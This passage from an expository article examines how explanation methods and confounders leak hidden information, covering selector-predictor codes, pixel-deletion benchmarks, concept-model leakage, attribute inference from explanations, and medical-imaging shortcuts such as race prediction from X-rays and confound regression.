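In their experiments, training came close to the 50 per cent solution. The sign of one input, X11, determined which of ten other inputs affected the output. INVASE, another method that trains selector and predictor together, marked X11 as important only about 51 per cent of the time. It found between 83 and 90 per cent of all the important inputs, and correcting only its mistakes on X11 would have raised this to at least 99.8 per cent. L2X marked X11 as important about 58 per cent of the time, but it missed roughly half of the important inputs overall, so its failures on X11 are weaker evidence of a code.

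There are two main remedies. Jethani and colleagues train the predictor beforehand on inputs with randomly hidden values, so it can't learn a code. Their method, REAL-X, always marked X11 as important. Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace hidden values with random draws from that feature's values in the dataset, so the predictor can't easily detect which values are missing. Their method marked X11 as important at a median rate of 100 per cent.

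Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible if the replacements follow the feature's distribution given the visible inputs. This is slightly too strong, because their proof treats the set of hidden inputs as fixed, but a selector chooses it after seeing the data. If the ice-cream selector hides the temperature on warm days and a random temperature replaces it, the predictor sees the wrong temperature on 21 per cent of days (0.7 × 0.3) and is right on the other 79 per cent. It would be right on only 71 per cent if the selector hid the temperature on the same share of days at random, so the code still conveys some information. But the code now reduces accuracy, so the honest strategy scores better if the penalty per input is small enough.

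In practice, their method also ignores correlations between inputs when it draws replacements, which could produce odd combinations that a predictor might learn to spot. This didn't happen in their tests, where the method recognised X11 more than 99 per cent of the time even with correlations of up to 0.9.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

A mask can also distort the evaluation of heat maps that were not trained to encode messages. A common test deletes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. But the model may fail simply because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 77 per cent to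 0.5 per cent. A new model trained on images with the same kind of deletions reached 64 per cent.

They therefore proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the heat map's score. By this measure, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

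But the retrained model, like the predictor, can learn what the deleted area looks like for each class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A perfect heat map highlights the object, and deleting the object leaves a grey patch in the same place. The retrained model predicts the label from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the perfect heat map gets a bad score.

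They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the deleted pixels have been filled in. I(x′; C) is the *mutual information* between image and class, meaning how much the image reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the remaining pixels give no information and the mask gives one bit, which is enough to determine the class. If the grey patch is visible, the third term is zero and the total is one bit, so the model can classify every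 image correctly. If the filling makes the patch undetectable, the third term is one bit and the total is zero, which correctly matches the first term.

The effect is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks for a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, without any pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a classifier given the full images.

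Their alternative, *remove and debias* (ROAD), fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deleted area much harder to detect. They tested it by deleting pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, which should rank attribution methods similarly. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a fixed filling colour. With the new filling, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99 per cent and prevents a model from learning from the masks.

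Agreement between two orders doesn't show that either is right, because both could share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias by blurring heat maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

Blurring could still make a noisy map more accurate, much as averaging improves a noisy measurement without adding new data. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained a model each time. Accuracy was 71 per cent with the scattered pixels and 28 per cent with the rectangle. Neither deletion was based on a model. The rectangle destroys more information because a missing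 pixel's neighbours are missing too, so heat maps with large connected areas score better on ROAR whether or not they are correct.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, still uses ROAD to check for leakage. ROAD fills in deleted pixels by assuming that neighbouring pixels are similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) restores pixels instead of deleting them. It plants a trigger that makes a model predict a chosen class, then restores the original pixels where the heat map is highest. These pixels come from the clean image, so they should contain little or no information about the chosen class.

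### Concept scores that hold more than the concept

*Concept models* build the explanation into the prediction. One part of the model scores an image for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and another part predicts the label, such as the bird's species, from those scores. A user can read and correct the scores. If the model has missed a bird's black wings, the user can set that score to 1, and the model updates its prediction.

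However, the scores can contain more information than the concepts. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The concept's true value is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. If a model scores one species 0.8 and the other 0.95, both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the difference between them reveals the species. Researchers call this *leakage*, and define it as a concept's score having more mutual information with the label than the concept's true value has. In this example, the score has one bit of mutual information with the species, compared with zero for the true value.

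*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) sets out the usual objections to leakage before defending some of it. If a user corrects a leaky score from 0.8 to 1, the correction may erase or alter the information hidden in the score, with unpredictable effects on the model's answer. A user who reads only the concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. The hidden information may also include shortcuts that fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the last objection as legitimate but sets it aside because any neural network can learn shortcuts.

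The defence starts from the fact that lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that can use only the concepts on a list without scales will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it scores fur and stripes. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies the information missing from the concepts and leaves the information about each concept in the part of the model that a correction changes.

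To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalizes the model during training for predicting wrong labels when it receives the true values of all the concepts. One experiment used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The clean model had learned to predict species from true concept values, so it could not learn a code. The leaky model had 500 unnamed numbers in addition to the 22 concept scores.

| Measure | Clean model | Leaky model |
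|---|---|---|
| Concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Top five weights shared with a clean model | 4.45 (second training run) | 4.31 |

The two models' concept scores were about equally good, but the leaky model was far more accurate and responded better to corrections. Its five largest weights for each species were nearly the same as the clean model's, whereas a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only about two of the five. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that common measures of interpretability do not favour the clean model, and that it is unclear in what sense a leaky model is less interpretable.

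The experiment refutes the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, although it can prevent them. Without the penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections. The experiment is weaker evidence about interpretability, because these measures would miss much of what critics worry about. Concept AUC depends only on whether the 22 scores are right, not on the 500 other numbers, so a model could get a perfect AUC while barely using the concepts. Comparing the top five weights is more relevant, but hundreds of smaller weights can together have more effect than those five, and a small weight matters a great deal if its input varies widely.

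The difference in accuracy supports the critics. The leaky model was right and the clean one wrong on at least a quarter of the test images, and even with all the true concepts supplied, the clean model was less accurate than the leaky model with several corrections. Many of the answers must therefore depend on the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the concepts are incomplete, the clean model is much less accurate and explains no more. That is a good reason to use the leaky model, but a user who sees "black wings" next to a correct answer cannot tell whether the answer depended on the wings.

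Measuring how well the concepts account for each model's behaviour could settle the dispute. An experimenter could take pairs of images with the same concept scores, swap their unnamed numbers and count how often the predicted species changes. People could then try to predict both models' answers from the concept scores, including after corrections and on images with a planted watermark. The interpretability objection would be much weaker if they predicted the leaky model's answers and failures as well as the clean model's. If the leaky model often surprised them, the objection would stand, and developers would have to weigh it against that model's accuracy.

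### Inferring race or sex from an attribution vector

An explanation that carries a hidden feature can also be a privacy risk. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether someone could infer a person's race or sex from an *attribution vector*, the list of importance scores for that person's attributes. They used four attribution methods and four datasets covering income, reoffending, law students and credit cards, and ran the test both with race and sex among the model's inputs and with both removed.

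Duddu and Boutet measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). When race and sex were among the inputs, the average F1 was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. This is not very surprising, because some explanation scores can reveal these features directly. In Integrated Gradients, for example, a score depends on the input's difference from a reference, which was the average here. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, that difference is negative for one sex and positive for the other, so the score can reveal the person's sex.

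Even when the developers had removed race and sex, the averages were 0.83 and 0.77. Some remaining attributes may be correlated with race or sex and act as proxies. Duddu and Boutet argue that the inference doesn't merely exploit such correlations, because race and sex had almost no linear correlation with the other attributes. But they report average correlations, in which positive and negative values can cancel. Several attributes can also jointly reveal something that none reveals alone, as two coin flips do in the XOR example.

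Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, set a stricter standard. The right comparison, they argue, is the same attacker without the explanation:

added leakage = success with the explanation − success without it

For inferred attributes, they ask for comparisons with the *prior* (how common each answer is), with other attributes that could stand in for the missing one, and with the model's prediction alone. They accept Duddu and Boutet's conclusion that explanations reveal more than predictions, but the published scores for the condition without race and sex only partly support it. The ranges below cover the four attribution methods, and the prediction-only scores come from an earlier study with the same set-up.

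| F1 score | Race, from explanation | Race, from prediction | Sex, from explanation | Sex, from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Reoffending | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Law students | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 |
| Credit cards | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 |

Explanations consistently do better than the prediction only on the income data, by 0.02 to 0.05. On the other data, the two are close or the prediction does better.

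The prior matters just as much, because always giving the same answer can produce a high F1. If 60 per cent of people in a dataset are women, answering "woman" every time gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. On the credit-card data, the inferences about sex had a precision of about 0.60 and an F1 of at most 0.74, roughly the same as always answering "woman".

The most informative comparison would be with the person's other attributes. Once the developers have removed race and sex, the attribution vector depends only on the model and those other attributes, so it can't contain more information about the person's sex than they do. An attacker who already knows those attributes, as in this condition, could in principle infer just as much without the explanation. The explanation adds to the risk mainly when it reaches someone who doesn't know the attributes, for example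 through a leaked report.

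## Medical data in which nobody planted the confounder

Hospitals create confounders without meaning to. One clinic buys a new scanner, another sends its urgent cases to a separate department, and a third serves a neighbourhood with an unusual mix of residents. These differences can leave traces in the images. Unlike someone who plants a watermark, someone who trains a model on hospital records has to work out afterwards what these traces are and how they relate to the label.

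### Beer and beans in a knee X-ray

In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a New Hampshire hospital network, published results for networks that predicted, from knee X-rays alone, whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They chose these hidden features as ones that a knee could hardly show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinics. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) quotes AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 is chance.

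The X-rays revealed several things that could stand in for diet. In a separate analysis of the same collection, reported in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinic with over 95 per cent accuracy and found that patients' demographics and outcomes varied between clinics. According to NHPR's public radio report *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research*, the images also revealed patients' race and sex and the model of X-ray machine. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* adds the year of the X-ray.

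A model could reach scores like these just by recognising the clinic. Suppose there are two clinics of equal size, and 60 per cent of patients at one and 30 per cent at the other avoid beer. A model that detects only the clinic would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.65, higher than the real score for beans.

The task works as a control because it is absurd. If a model had predicted a disease with an AUC of 0.73, many readers would have assumed it had found a subtle sign of the disease. Nobody expects eating beans to leave a sign in the knee, so the stand-ins are the only plausible explanation. The scores don't show how much each stand-in contributed, and some may be anatomical. For example, bone size is informative if men and women differ in how often they avoid beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the knee models produced spurious heat maps, so heat maps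 would not have helped a reader notice the problem.

Hill also says that when the researchers kept a model from learning one of these cues, it learned another that it had previously ignored. An unchanged score after removing a cue is therefore weak evidence that the original model didn't use it.

### Matching patients with broken hips

A model's diagnosis is harder to judge, because the image may contain both signs of the disease and confounders that correlate with it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues separated the two by changing the test cases. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system, 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. Other models trained on the same images identified the scanner perfectly (AUC 1.00) and often correctly predicted whether a doctor had marked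 the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

The test set had 207 images with a fracture and 5,763 without. Badgeley and colleagues matched each fracture image with the most similar unused fracture-free image, judging similarity by variables from patient and hospital records. They repeated the matching with longer and longer lists of variables and tested the same fracture model on each resulting set of images.

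| Fracture-free images in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection, about one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner, department and priority | 0.52 |

Every row uses the same model, which gives each image the same score, and only the comparison group changes. In the full test set, most fracture-free images came from patients and circumstances unlike those of the fracture cases, so a model could do well by recognising the circumstances. In the last row, those circumstances are about equally common in both groups, so a model that detects nothing else would score close to chance, while one that recognises broken bones would keep most of its score. The random selection shows that the smaller test set and the higher share of fractures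 did not cause the drop.

The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the predictions.

Matching doesn't show which variable the model relied on. Matching on symptoms also happened to even out the fracture rates of the two most-used scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be partly due to the scanner. The matched comparison may also be harder for a genuine but weak fracture detector, because elderly patients who have just fallen could have hips that look abnormal in other ways. The 95 per cent interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with a slight ability to detect fractures.

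Hip X-rays may still be informative despite this result. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 fracture images for training, shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels and used software to extract the labels from doctors' notes. They also tested an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Fewer variables were available for matching in that test, so it rules out only those variables as the explanation for the model's performance.

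A confounded score can still be useful, but a doctor may count the same evidence twice. If a patient is 85, has just fallen and has a high fracture score, the doctor may treat these as separate reasons for concern, even though the score partly reflects age and the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

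### Stand-ins for race

Although the hospital variables predicted fractures better than the images did, the best-known study of race and medical images had a different result. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images, in which radiologists generally believe they can't see race. When they tried to predict race from possible confounders alone, the predictions were much worse than those from the images.

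| Images | Possible confounders | AUC from confounders | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston | Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory | Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Mammograms, Emory | Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The chest X-ray models also worked well at hospitals that had not supplied their training data, with AUCs of at least 0.91. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the models were not relying on proxies. This conclusion is too strong, because the test covers only the listed confounders, as they were recorded. For example, body mass index is a single number, while a chest X-ray shows how fat is distributed. A model trained on data with equal disease rates had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits the conclusion less well, although either the balancing or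 a smaller training set could explain the drop.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct. An X-ray can't show race in that sense, so the models must be detecting anatomical, medical or technical stand-ins for it. No one has yet explained which stand-ins carry so much information.

Later work suggests that the way hospitals take the images helps models predict race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-rays pass through the chest, were major contributors to race prediction. It also cites a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which the distribution of grey levels was enough to predict race, without any information about where each level occurred in the image. Gichoya and colleagues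 had found that models could still predict race when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital, but patients at one hospital can still have their X-rays taken in different positions.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI models to describe how chest X-rays differ between racial groups. They also attribute race prediction to how the images were acquired instead of to anatomy. This is weaker evidence, because the system's top description was right about 47 per cent of the time on their own benchmark, and a classifier may not use the difference the system describes even if that difference is real.

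Models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, and their accuracy is easier to explain. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models on ultrasound videos from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. Models given a single view of the heart predicted race with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.63. Patients' diagnoses alone distinguished White patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62. Combining four views raised the video models' AUC on that task to 0.71, so the recorded diagnoses may not account for all of the models' accuracy.

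Duffy and colleagues then selected patients so that race correlated with sex or age to a chosen degree. At a setting of 80 per cent, 80 per cent of the White patients were men and 80 per cent of the other patients were women. Depending on the setting, the AUC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At 100 per cent, the race and sex labels match exactly, so the model can predict race by detecting only sex.

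The experiment shows that one confounder can produce almost any score in this range, but it does not show that sex did so in the original data. In those data, 58.5 per cent of White patients and 54.1 per cent of Black patients were men. By the total variation bound, predicting race from sex alone would give a balanced accuracy of at most 0.52. So balancing the sexes in the training data made little difference, lowering the AUC for White patients from 0.59 to 0.57.

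Matching patients on a suspected confounder can also fail to explain how a model predicts a hidden feature. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), an algorithm given only vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. When the groups were matched exactly by age, the AUC was 0.78. The algorithm evidently didn't rely mainly on age, but the result doesn't show which other differences between the groups it used.

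### Covering and cropping

Another way to look for the cue is to remove part of each image. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The two groups were matched for age and sex, and all the scans came from one site. The researchers trained a new classifier for each version of the images.

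| Input | Accuracy in predicting race |
|---|---|
| Full image | 96% |
| Full image with the heart blurred | 91% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55% |
| Experts' outlines of the heart chambers, without the image | 74% |

Chance is 50 per cent, so most of the usable information seems to lie outside the heart. Heat maps for the full images were consistent with this. They were strongest on the heart in only 6 per cent of cases, on other parts of the body, such as fat under the skin, in 42 per cent, and on image artefacts in 50 per cent.

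The figures in the middle of the table are harder to interpret than they look. The blur covered exactly the area that the experts had outlined, and outlines alone allowed 74 per cent accuracy, so the shape of the blurred patch may have been informative, like the shape of the masks in tests that delete pixels. The 55 per cent for cropped images probably understates how informative the heart is, because the crops also show the chambers, yet this classifier did much worse than the one that received only their outlines. Perhaps the heart's position in the full frame is informative, or a few hundred participants were too few to learn from the crops.

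A high score from one region alone shows that the region contains enough information to predict the label, and a high score without it shows that the region isn't necessary. A low score shows only that this classifier, with this training, found little information in what it was given. None of these scores establishes what a classifier trained on full images relies on, because a separate classifier was trained on each version of the images. Testing that reliance requires editing the images while keeping the classifier fixed, but the edits may change its output simply because they are unlike anything in its training data.

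These tests can achieve little when information is repeated across the image, as it is in chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and measured how well models could predict race. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a model trained on a single square did almost as well as one trained on the whole image. Many regions are therefore sufficient for the prediction and none is necessary, so the tests can't trace it to a single region. Models could still predict race even after filtering had left nothing the radiologists could recognise as an X-ray.

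Finding the right region also doesn't identify the cue within it, since a model may use the wrong feature there, as *Mask of Truth* (2025) notes. It found strong evidence of shortcuts by masking parts of chest X-rays, but performance on masked eye photographs showed no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection.

Lee and colleagues consider body fat the likely cue outside the heart. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 compared with 26.9), and when the researchers controlled for both this and age, accuracy fell from 96 to 55 per cent. But body mass index alone can't explain so large a drop. Given the reported averages and spreads, a rule based only on body mass index would predict race correctly about 57 per cent of the time, so controlling for it should have left most of the accuracy intact.

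Choosing different participants may also have changed the difference in scan dates between White participants and the others. In the main sample, White participants happened to have been scanned earlier, on average, and small changes in the scanning procedure could leave artefacts that indicate when an image was taken. Matching for scan year made no difference to the researchers' other models, which trace the outline of the heart, but they didn't run that check on the race classifier.

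### Whether a diagnostic model uses race

A model may ignore race when it learns another task, even if it could be trained to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, then trained a probe to predict race from the model's activations. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on images from the same hospital and 0.62 on images from another, far below the AUCs of models trained to predict race.

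Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the second figure to 0.59 and hardly affected the diagnostic AUC (0.738 compared with 0.742). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the second figure further, to 0.57, but the diagnostic AUC also fell, to 0.70. On images from the original hospital, neither method changed the probe's results much. Cropping narrowed the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital, but widened it slightly at the original hospital, from 0.033 to 0.035. Reducing the information about race in the activations therefore didn't reliably make the diagnoses more equal.

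Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, predicted race from mammograms with 87 per cent accuracy. Their model for rating breast density showed no substantial differences in performance between Black, White and Asian women, even though its training data had included no Asian women. This is reassuring about the model's errors, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored race. Density varies between the groups, so a model could use race as a clue and still be about equally accurate for each.

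### Subtracting the confounder

Matching discards a lot of data. Badgeley and colleagues' fully matched test set kept 411 of 5,970 images. Researchers who can't afford such losses often try to subtract the confounder from the data, a procedure known as *confound regression*:

1. For each feature, fit a linear regression that predicts its value from the confounder.
2. Subtract the prediction from the feature.
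3. Train the model on what is left, the *residuals*.

If the confounder is a yes-or-no variable, the regression predicts each group's average, so the second step subtracts that average from everyone in the group. This can add information instead of removing it. Suppose a dataset has ten people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and ten without. The only feature is whether a person speaks fast (1) or not (0), and six people in the first group and five in the second speak fast. In the extreme case, the confounder is the diagnosis itself.

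| Group | Average | Residual if the person speaks fast | Residual if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| No ADHD | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Before the subtraction, the best rule is to guess "ADHD" for the fast speakers, which is right for 11 of the 20 people. Afterwards, each residual value occurs in only one group, and a rule that checks for 0.4 and −0.6 is right for all 20. The regression worked as intended, because the residuals average zero in both groups and are uncorrelated with the diagnosis. A linear model therefore couldn't use them to predict the diagnosis. But a decision tree, which splits the data at cut-off values, needs only three cuts to separate the groups perfectly.

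The information comes from the subtraction itself, because choosing which average to subtract requires knowing the person's group. With a real confounder, such as depression, the residuals would reveal who is depressed. If 80 per cent of depressed people in the data had ADHD and 20 per cent of the others did, a decision tree could reach 80 per cent accuracy even if speech had nothing to do with ADHD.

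Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect on real data in *Confound-leakage* by using the label as the confounder. In one task, a small decision tree predicted which bank customers would take out a term deposit. Subtracting the label from the features raised the tree's AUC from 0.75 to 0.98, although the adjusted features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

The regression might have caused this rise by removing noise that hid a real signal. To test this, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled every feature across customers before the regression, so that the features contained no information about who would take out a deposit. The AUC was 0.52 without the regression and again 0.98 with it, so in that case the information must have come from the regression.

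Real confounders are only partly correlated with the label. When Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounders with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the label, they found signs of leakage in five of ten benchmark datasets. They also tried to diagnose ADHD in 126 people from 6,016 measurements of their speech. Removing the effects of age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, and removing only the effect of the depression score raised it to 0.91.

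With shuffled speech measurements, the model still reached 0.84 after the depression score was subtracted. It also reached 0.84 using only the part of each measurement that the regression had predicted from depression, which contains no information except the depression score. Most of the apparent success at diagnosing ADHD from speech could therefore be achieved with a depression questionnaire alone. A clinic that used the model could misdiagnose depressed patients because of the subtraction, which was meant to prevent such errors.

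Hamdan and colleagues advise researchers to be suspicious if a score rises after they remove a confounder, and to repeat the analysis with shuffled features. But a low score on shuffled features doesn't rule out leakage. In one of their simulations, the original features leaked even though the shuffled ones scored low.

### What each method guarantees

Matching, balancing and regression can all make a confounder's correlation with the label or the features disappear, but they offer different guarantees.

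| Method | What it guarantees | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: choose a similar control for each case | Similar distributions of the chosen variables in both groups, as far as good matches exist | Differences within the pairs, and variables that nobody recorded |
| Balancing: select data so that the confounder is equally common under every label | The confounder alone carries no information about the label in those data | Other confounders, including combinations with the balanced one |
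| Regression: subtract what the confounder predicts | No linear correlation between the confounder and any single feature in the data used for the fit | Differences in the shape of the distributions, patterns across features, and leaked information |

The first two come closer than regression to matching whole distributions, as the total variation bound requires. Regression equalises only averages, which may be enough for a linear model, but decision trees and neural networks can exploit the remaining differences.

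Matching or balancing the test data shows whether a model's score depended on the chosen variables, without changing the model. Matching or balancing the training data removes the reward for using those variables as a shortcut, although a model may still use them as suppressors. It does not show whether a model that someone else has already trained relies on them.

Hamdan and colleagues cite work showing that selecting data can create new confounding, or raise a score by discarding the cases that are hardest to classify. Lee and colleagues matched their participants carefully for age and sex, but the groups still differed in scan year. Shuffling the attributes of invented people avoids this problem because it also breaks the links to unrecorded properties, at least on average, but researchers cannot reassign fractures among real patients.
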